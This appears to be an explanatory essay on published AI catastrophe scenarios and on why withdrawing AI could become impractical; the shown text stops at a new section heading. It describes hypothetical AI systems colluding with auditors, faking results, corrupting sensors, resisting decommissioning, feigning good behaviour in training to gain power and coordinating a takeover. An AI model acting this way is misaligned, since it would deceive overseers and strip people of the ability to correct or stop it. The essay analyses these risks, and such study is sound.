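# How AI catastrophe scenarios portray switching off AI becoming unthinkable

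## Which scenarios are these, and what does switching AI off mean in them?

An AI catastrophe scenario is a story or argument about how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety researchers write them to make an abstract worry concrete enough to argue about. Several of the best-known scenarios include a point after which people can no longer withdraw the AI systems they rely on, or no longer want to. The four scenarios below, published between 2019 and 2025, differ considerably on when that point comes and what causes it.

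Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), published two informal stories on online AI safety forums. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world run by systems that pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as reported crime in place of actual crime. Either people slowly lose any real ability to influence where society goes, or automation failures cascade suddenly. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021) follows one such world in more detail and ends with people "either dead or totally disempowered". Some readers have taken the slow ending of the 2019 story to be gentler than it is. One commenter complained that its phrasing hides the robot armies that would exist by then, and pointed to a Vox article that had summarised the outcome as human irrelevance.

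Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021, for researchers and institutions that think about existential risk. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is his term for a process that stays on course no matter which agents carry out its steps. His main example is the production web, a network of automated firms that trade with one another and need no input from outside. He tells three versions of this story, which differ in whether software takes over management or engineering first and in how the banks respond. Every version ends in human extinction, with no single person, company or machine mainly responsible.

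The third account is an academic paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, which has no characters or dates. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue from six claims that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no system ever tries to seize power. They expect the loss to be permanent. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, and the paper treats extinction as a plausible outcome.

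*AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast that gives dates for the events it predicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain up to 2027 and beyond, and splits into two endings when a committee decides whether to slow down over a suspect model. The race branch ends with the AIs destroying humanity. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the slowdown branch afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

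### Three sizes of withdrawal

People use "switching off AI" to describe acts of very different scale. A company can retire one model, as developers do when a newer version replaces it. One or more governments can ban a kind of system, such as weapons that choose their own targets, and leave everything else running. Or a society can try to run its economy without any AI. All three withdraw AI from service, but a company that easily retires a model learns almost nothing about whether its country could manage without AI.

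The four accounts involve withdrawing AI on different scales. In *AI 2027*, the decision at which the story branches concerns one model. Christiano's and Critch's stories concern something close to the whole economy, and Critch argues explicitly that shutting down any particular AI system or company would not be enough to prevent the process he describes. Kulveit and colleagues consider reliance on AI in work, government and culture at once, so withdrawal in their account would have to bring human labour and judgement back into all three. A scenario in which shutting down one model succeeds therefore does not contradict one in which withdrawing AI from an entire economy is hopeless.

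A practical shutdown is a withdrawal that people have the means to carry out and whose consequences they would accept, not just one that someone can describe. Whether one exists often depends on who else takes part. A firm or state may be unable to bear the consequences of withdrawing alone (a unilateral withdrawal) but able to bear those of withdrawing together with all its competitors (a joint withdrawal).

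### Four questions for any scenario

However much AI is to be switched off, a reader can ask four questions about a scenario. Can people physically stop the systems? Can they cope without them? Can rivals agree to stop together? Does anyone want to stop? The answer to any one of these can be no while the other three are yes, so calling a shutdown "impossible" does not specify the obstacle. A hospital that uses an AI system to schedule its operating theatres, beds and staff illustrates the differences.

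Suppose the hospital's clerks could go back to paper tomorrow, neighbouring hospitals would do the same, and everyone wants the system gone. The withdrawal still fails if nobody can stop the software. Perhaps it runs on servers abroad, the supplier has gone bankrupt, no one has the administrator's password, and the system keeps texting shifts to nurses and booking patients into theatres. This failure would be unlikely in a hospital, and a scenario that depends on it needs an account of how people lost the ability to switch the system off.

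In another version of the hospital example, the off-switch works but the clerks are gone. They left ten years ago, nobody trained replacements, and the hospital now treats a third more patients than anyone could schedule by hand. Even if the staff were desperate to drop the system and every other hospital were ready to drop it on the same day, switching it off would mean cancelled operations and probably some deaths.

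A hospital that still employs its clerks could manage without its AI scheduler as long as other hospitals stopped using theirs too. But if a competitor keeps its scheduler and its shorter waiting times, insurers will move their contracts there, and the hospital that stopped alone may not survive. What a hospital loses by stopping first therefore belongs under the question about rivals, separate from the question of what people lose when everyone does without the system.

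Finally, suppose that the switch works, the clerks are ready and the competitor would go along. Nobody suggests switching the scheduler off, because waiting times are short and the rosters seem fair. If the scheduler has been putting off patients whose cases would spoil its figures, nobody will be able to tell from the figures. Unlike the overworked hospital without clerks, which wants to stop but couldn't cope, this hospital doesn't want to stop. "Wanting" here means seeing a reason to be rid of the system, however disruptive that would be.

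Timing also matters. The last workable moment is the latest point in a scenario at which practical shutdown is still possible, and the point of recognition is when people agree that they need to stop. A hospital that discovers the postponed patients while it still employs its clerks can act on the discovery, but the discovery is of little use once the clerks have gone.

### Dependence on machines before AI

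The idea that people might come to rely on machines too heavily to turn them off is much older than AI research. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace the wider fear of machine supremacy from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Alan Turing, who in 1951 warned the public to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually.

Butler's text is a letter to the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius" and headed *Darwin Among the Machines*. Parts of it are plainly a joke (he looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines), but Butler also argues that machines will end up supreme, because they improve far faster than animals do and people spend more and more of their lives tending them. He calls for the destruction of every machine of every sort. If that is impossible, he says, "the mischief is already done", because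 people have made a race of beings they cannot destroy, and they accept their own servitude.

That last step is too quick, because "impossible" could mean that people lack the power to destroy the machines, that they would starve without them, or that they don't want to try. Butler shifts between these meanings within a sentence. The dependence his letter describes is also mutual, which weighs against that step. Machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all build them, and he expects this to last until machines can reproduce by themselves. The production web scenario depicts a world where machines no longer need people in these ways.

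The editor's note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, which reprints the letter, links it to the origin of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to the introduction to an online copy of *Darwin Among the Machines*, the people in the novel destroy all machines invented after a certain date, to keep machines from evolving a form of consciousness. They ban only one kind of system, whereas in the letter Butler had demanded a return to life without any machines.

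In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), each person lives in a single underground room, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light and conversation. People grow more dependent on it by small steps that almost everyone welcomes. The authorities abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface. Apart from a few lecturers, people accept this quietly because visiting the surface has come to seem vulgar. No one alive understands the Machine as a whole, and people begin to pray to it. When the music develops a fault and the bathwater starts to stink, they complain at first and then get used to it.

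Nobody in Forster's "The Machine Stops" tries to switch the Machine off. It breaks down by itself, the apparatus meant to repair it also needs repair, and the inhabitants die in the dark. "The Machine Stops" therefore illustrates two of the four failures, that shutdown would be unbearable and that nobody wants it, but not a machine that resists its makers. It also shows that people who could not survive switching a machine off would die if it broke down, a danger that talk of shutdown can hide.

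The passage closest to the modern scenarios forecasts that people would drift into dependence on intelligent machines until "turning them off would amount to suicide". It comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*. He had found it in a preprint of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quotes the passage and names Kaczynski only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but wrote that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this single passage.

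In Kaczynski's argument, people let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until the decisions that keep it running are beyond human ability. The machines are then in effective control, although nobody chose to hand over power and no machine seized it. People can still reach the switch, so the argument rests on the consequences of using it. Kaczynski does not consider here whether people might have kept enough human skill in reserve to survive switching the machines off. He also describes a second case, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and the danger to everyone else comes from that elite.

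### What kind of evidence a scenario is

A scenario is imagined, so at best it shows that a chain of steps is coherent, and it lets critics say which step they reject. Detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as told. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Christiano likewise wrote in *What failure looks like* that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. When a commenter listed scenarios the post had left out, Christiano replied that a story in which business goes on much as usual helps separate objections to there being any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as war or very fast progress. Later in the thread, a commenter worried that one vivid story would stick in readers' minds as the main thing to fear.

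Christiano wrote that in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes, so it is not his central forecast. The percentiles can't be multiplied to get the story's probability, because the axes are not independent (harder alignment makes a worse outcome more likely) and a percentile only places a story within a range. He called the story "pretty informal" and described it as the latest in a long series of gradually improving attempts.

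Critch addresses the problem of detail by telling three versions of his story, with different actors and a different order of events. If all three end the same way, the outcome does not depend on any one of them. However, all three assume the same competitive pressure, and his appeal to readers who find the stories "not-too-hard to envision" supports only the claim that the pressure is easy to imagine. Kulveit and colleagues rely more on data. They cite consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and labour's share at around 60% as signs of how much the present economy depends on human wants and human work. Their account of what would follow if that dependence ended rests on argument rather than these figures, and a reader can test the argument premise by premise.

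Kokotajlo and his co-authors claim the most for their scenario, *AI 2027*. Their stated goal is predictive accuracy, and they deny that the scenario is a recommendation. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they also call their task impossible and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They describe the later part as much less grounded, and they think progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they depict. In November 2025 they added a note that, when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

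The committee's decision falls in this less certain stretch, which as of October 2026 is still in the future. In an earlier scenario, from August 2021, one member of the team correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But success in forecasting technology and trade policy gives little evidence about whether a committee would stop a dangerous model.

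The four accounts are also not independent, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were. Christiano credited his 2021 story to a community that had been refining such stories together, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. Critch cited Scott Alexander's idea of an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans. Kulveit and colleagues cite both Alexander and Christiano, and Alexander rewrote the text of *AI 2027*.

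Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran an early survey of how specialists rated such stories in August 2020 and published it in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Two of the five were the slow and the sudden halves of *What failure looks like*. The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual respondents disagreed sharply, however. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

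Survey results depend on who is asked. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander recalled an earlier survey of 550 people with varying claims to be AI experts. Those from philosophy and other speculative fields put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. The 2020 respondents all came from the field that produces catastrophe scenarios, and they had to assume a catastrophe, so their answers don't estimate how likely one is. They also answered before the production web, Christiano's second story, *Gradual Disempowerment* or *AI 2027* had appeared.

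## When does stopping become impossible in the slow proxy-failure stories?

Christiano doesn't give a date for the loss of control in either of his stories, but the order of events shows roughly when stopping is last possible. Part I of *What failure looks like* begins with a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand the question. Christiano adds that it is easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources.

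Machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for the ones that score best, which helps much more with goals that can be measured than with goals that can't. For now, people steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects that kind of reasoning to lose influence to reasoning refined by trial and error, until measurable goals determine society's direction.

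The proxies then stop tracking the goals they stood for. A police force whose systems aim to reduce complaints and increase people's sense of security may at first do this by preventing crime, but later by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who falsely persuade them that they have succeeded.

For a while people can repair the damage by noticing that the police figures mislead, choosing better ones and forbidding the worst kinds of manipulation. But as the world becomes more complicated, good repairs become too hard for people to work out. They hand that job to systems that also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target. If a government builds one to catch misleading police statistics and scores it on how few statistical scandals come to light, it can do well by making scandals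 harder to uncover. In the end, Christiano writes, large attempts at reform meet opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". These systems can all resist without a common plan, because a reform that would worsen many of their scores gives each of them its own reason to oppose it.

The last workable moment to stop in Part I, if there is one, probably comes late in the period of repair, while people can still tell a good fix from a bad one. It could pass unnoticed. Christiano claims there may be no discrete point at which people generally agree that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses a problem, but its pushes for reform are mostly badly aimed. Educated elites are unsure, with some reason, because people really are getting richer for a while and what the machines do looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. People can argue in good faith about whether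 the machines' purposes are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. If Christiano is right, recognition may never come at all, so a policy of stopping once the harm is clear may never take effect.

Christiano also grants that some states "may really put on the brakes", so in his story some governments have both the wish and the means to do so. They then fall behind economically and militarily. They also look poorer, and the appearance of prosperity is one of the goals the system is optimizing for. Christiano asserts this without estimating how fast a cautious state would fall behind. His argument also covers only states that slow down alone, and he doesn't explain in Part I why the major powers couldn't slow down together.

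One commenter under the post expected people to solve Part I more or less by default. The commenter argued that as AI becomes more capable, people can use it to improve their own reasoning, so that reasoning need not stay as weak as the story assumes. Christiano's second story gives some reason to doubt this, because the people in it have excellent AI tutors and still lose track of what is happening.

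### A factory and its auditors

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes what happens between the first successes and the end. ("Outer alignment" means giving an AI system the right objective.) Christiano mentions a factory that colludes with its auditors, and that factory can illustrate the whole story. Here, it makes water pumps and has a single owner. Those two details are added, but the stages are Christiano's.

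During the initial boom, AI systems run a factory and help design its robots, and other AI systems decide to invest in it based on automated audits. The people involved can still make sense of everything. US defence officials mostly want the boom to go as fast at home as in China, because even a few years' delay now looks as if it could make the country irrelevant. At this stage the owner could still close the factory immediately and lose only money.

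Then the engineers can no longer explain why one robot design is better than another. The owner stops choosing designs that look sensible and starts choosing by results, such as pumps sold and audited revenue. Soon the factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and produces an excellent fourth-quarter report despite having no revenue. A similar failure occurs in a war game, where the drones defending a city let the enemy take it as long as they can corrupt the communications so that all appears well.

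These failures are easy to fix. When a later audit corrects the figures, the developers train the factory's system on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. They also assign auditors to check the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices and record their email.

An invented example shows why this works and where it would stop working. Suppose the factory's system gains 10 points for a false sale if nobody finds out and loses 100 if somebody does. If the probability of discovery is p, a false sale earns 10(1 − p) − 100p points on average. That is −12 when p is 20%, so the system does better by staying honest, and +4.5 when p is 5%, so it does better by committing fraud. The owner can deter fraud by raising the penalty or hiring more auditors, as long as there is some chance of discovery. But a system that can make discovery impossible gains its 10 points however large the penalty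 is, so better oversight removes only the frauds that people would eventually have found.

By the next stage the factory mostly makes parts for other automated factories, so hardly any human customer can judge its products. Its owner needs talking points from an AI assistant to discuss the business. Christiano compares society at this stage to passengers on an accelerating train that is already moving too fast to jump off. People still understand enough to shut everything down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But no country can stop alone unless it accepts military irrelevance, and its AI systems can give it good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't.

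This is the last point in the story when stopping could work, and only if governments withdraw together. The chance to withdraw alone has already passed, perhaps as early as the boom, when defence officials began to worry about falling behind. Christiano never describes an attempt at a joint shutdown, although his governments are able to agree and a little later sign treaties that prevent some of the worst abuses. They seem to lack a strong enough reason to stop. People are frightened, but they are also getting beautiful new homes and products they love, and they have fixed every failure they could see, so nobody can point to a clear harm.

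Competition in this story explains why nobody can stop alone. It isn't what turns the machines against people, a point Christiano disputed with Critch.

Regulators do respond to the next crisis, in which drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, and nobody can trace them to a legally responsible person. They solve the problem with more cameras, complicated bookkeeping and complete inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone. The pump factory goes on the list, which an automated regulator keeps up to date. People don't understand how any of this works, but they can see that they are safe. Governments also screen each proposal for its effect on competitiveness and strongly prefer those that cost nothing, so a shutdown would be rejected every time, whatever its other merits.

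After that, warnings stop being useful. Earlier, AI watchdogs could explain why some development was dangerous, and people acted on these warnings. Now suppose the owner hears that the pump factory is making weapons. One AI auditor finds no problem. Another, trained to be more sceptical, always finds a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way the owner would understand. Each would give the same report whether or not there were weapons, so neither report is evidence. The owner goes to the plant, takes a machine apart and finds components nobody can identify. Tracing a part through the supply chain doesn't reveal what it is for.

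By this stage, people don't understand any of the systems. Christiano writes that everything is now out of their hands, but he describes no event that caused this. His story suggests that a government might be unable to enforce a shutdown, because machines built the communications network and run the army, and AI systems maintain the arrangements meant to stop anyone from raising a private army. No one in the story orders a shutdown, so the reader never learns when such an order would have begun to fail.

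Finally, the detection machinery breaks down. The machines plant security flaws in sensors or physically destroy them. They seize datacentres and permanently replace the training data with good news. They stop or kill people who try to intervene. The factory's owner, if still alive, continues to receive reports of excellent quarterly results. The experts who think about it aren't surprised, and they don't believe an earlier warning would have saved them. New sensors could only have supported measures they already had. To improve the measures, someone had to think of a danger nobody was yet checking for, and people did that far too slowly.

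Much depends on how fast this happens. Christiano imagined a somewhat strange world giving way to runaway technological change in about three years, and guessed that the real figure would be between 3 and 30. He thought a slower version would be much less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He left out how alignment research would go with help from AI systems, though he said a lot depends on it. He also thought a messier version was likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere much earlier. People would then have plenty of reasons to stop, but the institutions that might organise a stop would be breaking down.

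The story also assumes that the systems still aim to make things look good to people. If they had some other goal, and behaved well in training only to gain power later, they wouldn't need to corrupt every sensor. They would only need to stop people from taking back the resources the systems controlled. Christiano expects failure to come somewhat earlier in that case, and more cameras would do much less to prevent it.

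### Too dependent to survive a failure

Part II of the 2019 post considers that possibility. Developers train an AI system by searching through many possible ways of behaving and keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because performing well in training is a good way to get influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries that a great many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so they might be doing roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to scheme. Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to weed out, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best way to get it.

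At first such systems make themselves useful, but occasionally one fails badly. An automated company steals money and disappears, or a law enforcement system begins seizing resources and defends itself when people try to decommission it. People understand the danger in general terms but can't tell how large it is. Because guarding against it may be expensive, they may wait for a clear warning, but if they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would provide it.

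Meanwhile, dependence on AI grows until society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once. On this route, stopping is workable only until that point, which has no visible sign and depends on circumstances. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. So a country might be able to manage without its AI systems in a quiet year but not during a war. In this scenario, a few systems go wrong after a local shock, their failures push others into conditions unlike any they trained on, and frightened people make things worse.

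Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand this kind of failure without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on the machines, and that effort "might itself be very expensive". A hospital, for example, would have to keep paying clerks for years while its scheduling software worked well, before any failure had shown that the clerks were needed.

He adds a version with no visible disaster. Military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. Here the people in charge do recognise the problem, all at once, but recognising it doesn't help because their panicked response depends on the same automated institutions.

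One commenter objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another. The commenter added that the world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Another commenter replied that simultaneous takeovers can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords around the same time. The first commenter then narrowed the question to whether the systems that would gain from a catastrophe could coordinate against the rest. That seemed hard if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

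Christiano answered this kind of objection more fully in a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He argued that a single misbehaving AI system isn't generally a problem in a world full of AI systems, because the others will oppose it or alert people. A system has reason to join a takeover only if the others join too. This creates two stable situations, rather like those before a human revolt. Either every system behaves because it expects the rest to crush a rebel, or none is deterred because each expects the rest to rebel. A war could shift the systems from the first situation to the second by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. A run of strange events could do the same by convincing more and more systems that people were losing control. A takeover is easier to start when fewer systems are needed. If 60 out of 100 would have to join, a lone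 rebel fails, but if 5 are enough, a handful of early failures could bring in the rest.

When Christiano gave the talk, he thought the world had not yet crossed this threshold. He said that people would probably have been OK if every system trained with deep learning had turned on them at once. He also said that even in the futures he is optimistic about, AI systems eventually could take over if they all acted together. In those futures, people hold back until they are confident that the systems wouldn't try. In his account, then, people can lose the ability to withdraw AI without catastrophe, but only if they are right about how the systems will behave, because they can no longer correct a mistake.

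In the talk, Christiano also cast some doubt on learning from warnings. If an AI system disables the server it runs on and its developers train it not to, it may learn to behave, or it may learn that small misbehaviour gets caught and only something much bigger could succeed. He didn't know which it would learn.

### Shulman's two objections

Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, was the commenter who complained about the hidden robot armies. He argued that people eventually couldn't win a fight against the armies even if everyone united.

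Christiano agreed that he had communicated the end state badly, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected failure to come before robot armies could defeat a united humanity, because people could lose more easily in other ways than in a clean war. Stressing the armies might make unity look like a solution when it is only a stopgap. He also didn't expect machines in Part I to be killing people in the short term. Developers can probably train systems to do things that will look acceptable on video. The videos still look fine once society has gone off course, and people can't understand the complicated facts that would show them what is wrong.

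Shulman was not satisfied, because Christiano had himself written about AI systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely kind of failure, though he thought people would probably avoid catastrophe altogether. If they did fail, he expected them to have solved enough of the problem to prevent such blatant tampering for a long time.

He also conceded that Part I, which covers "the last moments where we could have actually done something to avoid doom", "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. If people are looking at a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, they may not much care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He expected an outright robot takeover to follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. So the story is "slow" in the sense that no single step ends human control, even though the whole process might be quick.

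Shulman also objected that half-aligned worlds are unstable. He thought people whose AI is fairly well aligned would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would undo harms such as social media feeds built to maximise clicks, while people who had lost the power to undo things would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine an exception in which AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI systems stay under human control. Japan might then still be able to withdraw its AI after the other two countries no longer could, though it would face a threat from both.

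If Shulman is right, the long, muddled period in which people are rich and uneasy hardly exists, and society either recovers or loses control quickly. Christiano's 2021 story contains something like a reply, though he didn't present it as one. The pump factory's owner uses AI to correct AI several times, and every correction succeeds by every measure the owner has. The disagreement is therefore about whether fairly well-aligned AI can help people fix faults they can't measure. If it can, the period of repair could last long enough to save people.

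### Why people could not take the work back

In 2021 Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Christiano why it would be hard to take work back from AI systems. Christiano gave two reasons. The first was that if nothing else does the work nearly as efficiently, people have no good way to opt out, and opting out together might be a very hard coordination problem. The second was that people may not know whether things are going well. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. If it turned out that the systems were working against people, they might already have seized the mechanisms for giving the work to anyone else. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would then oppose reversing the change.

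The first reason applies even while the systems are perfectly obedient, though an agreement among rivals could weaken it. The second applies only once the systems could resist, and no agreement among people would remove it. This fits the accelerating train, which people could at first have stopped by acting together but later perhaps could not have stopped at all.

Christiano also told Filan that unless people were really careful, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that mattered. People would then have "a problem at the moment when the humans go to turn them all off". By default he expected something quieter, with humanity like a very rich person who gives instructions that come to nothing and can never find out whom to hold responsible. But he expected this slow drift only because he thought people wouldn't push back very hard. If they did, he thought the result would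 look more like violent conflict. The calm endings of his stories therefore aren't evidence that people could have stopped at a late stage if they had wanted to.

He gave Filan a rough estimate of one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. In the slow stories, most of the time available for agreeing on a joint withdrawal would probably fall within that period.

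### Christiano's later view

By 2026 Christiano thought the danger was much closer. His September statement on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, warns of an "irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three public lectures he gave in Toronto that November. He saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly even odds of one if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. His idea of a takeover is close to the loss of practical shutdown. Anyone who tried to stop the systems, including Donald Trump, would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

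The main worry is now a sudden acceleration as AI automates AI research, which is a departure from the slow story. Christiano allowed for this in 2019, writing that with fast enough progress the same basic problems would play out inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Some of the factory example still applies. According to the introduction to the lectures, AI models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. This supports the step in which the factory responds to fines for fraud by hiding it better, though it doesn't show that a system could escape every auditor.

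The lectures also cover what happens when a government tries to stop. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano still saw a risk in going without AI while rivals use it. Christiano had also warned, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other, a danger the 2019 post leaves mostly in the background. Ordinary people might be unable to tell whether AI had caused the crisis or whether a government or company was abusing AI. In the 2019 story people fail to agree because the situation is ambiguous, whereas here the AI system deliberately adds to the ambiguity during an attempted shutdown.

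The risk of theft gives Christiano another reason to doubt that a developer could stop halfway. In an interview quoted by thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that slowing down during a rapid acceleration would be "very costly and painful", partly because a powerful system held back for safety reasons might leak or be stolen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his proposal that the labs pause work on better algorithms until they can protect both their models and their research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the system, and the labs would be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

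## Why can no government stop the automated firms of the production web?

Competition drives the whole disaster in Critch's production web, whereas in Christiano's stories it keeps countries from stopping alone but the machines' faulty goals cause the harm. In the first version of Critch's story, labeled 1a in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival software companies use it to build "management assistants". These programs go through a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly, down to settling conflicts between colleagues. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and companies that don't use it heavily begin to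 fall behind.

The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they come to trade heavily with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy with "precision manufacturers", whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. One firm writes software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

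Regulators then lose sight of what the firms are doing. Human-run banks are too slow for companies that make deals at machine speed, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors have no paper trail to follow. (Some digital currencies keep a permanent public ledger, so this step holds only if auditors can't read or interpret the ledger.) US antitrust law relies on a consumer welfare standard, under which courts ask roughly whether a company's conduct leaves its customers worse off. Antitrust lawsuits against these firms fail because their customers are getting plenty of goods at very low prices, though a legislature could still change the standard.

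By this time even the automated companies' board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. People eventually become certain that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. The firms no longer have to keep people content, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

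In Critch's scenario, the firms' facilities are well defended and spread all over the world, so they would be hard to switch off by force. Even a government that captured every one of them would still need another way to feed its population. Critch doesn't say when the last chance to stop the firms comes, but it is probably in the few years when companies are replacing their staff and former workers could still come back. Hardly anyone has a reason to act in those years, because goods are getting cheaper and the people who lose their jobs retire in comfort.

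### Three other versions

In version 1b, engineering is automated before management, but the ending is the same. Programmers let coding software run their projects, companies use it to write negotiating programs, and one firm later builds software that does managers' work.

Banks and regulators both respond better in version 1c. Some banks automate themselves to handle the firms' transactions, so the firms don't need a new currency. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on each firm's spending, how it serves the firm's business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries attract firms by demanding less. Their exports and output boom, and stricter countries either loosen their rules or fall behind. Even a competent, well-informed regulator can fail, because the firms can move to another country.

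Version 1c is also the only one in which anybody asks for a shutdown. Some citizens ask officials to close the production web and return to an economy centred on people. Governments find that they could do this only by fighting a civil war against both the firms and the people who depend on them to survive, so no shutdown occurs.

Critch spends one sentence on this, but it comes closest to explaining why no government can act. The government faces machines and also its own citizens, many of whom would lose their livelihood or their food. The appeal also comes before people generally agree that the firms are dangerous, so the petitioners are asking their neighbours to risk hunger over a threat they don't yet believe in. If every country withdrew from the web together, none would lose business to the others, but each would still have a civil war at home. Keeping enough farms and suppliers outside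 the web might do more, because people who could buy food elsewhere would have less reason to fight for the firms.

Version 1d fits the story into roughly two years. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and, to get people using it, gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by code instead of managers. Five exist by day 30, and by day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. Some DAOs run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, chosen to make them more willing to make deals.

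One rich DAO then buys controlling shares in real estate companies and builds free solar-powered homes, with robotic farms to feed people. By the end of the first year it is building 100,000 houses a day. Because house prices fall, many homeowners receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to deter them from pressing for regulation. Some religious leaders call this a miracle. A few officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good. At 100,000 houses a day and four people to a house, housing a billion people would take almost seven years, and many people who might support a ban would still be waiting for their free house.

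The DAOs use threats as well as gifts. Early in the second year, one brokers a deal to rid the world of nuclear weapons, and lethal drones are sent to some heads of state to pressure them to comply. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each new factory builds five others a day until its resources run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week, which leaves governments very little time to agree on a response.

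### Why shutting down one firm does not help

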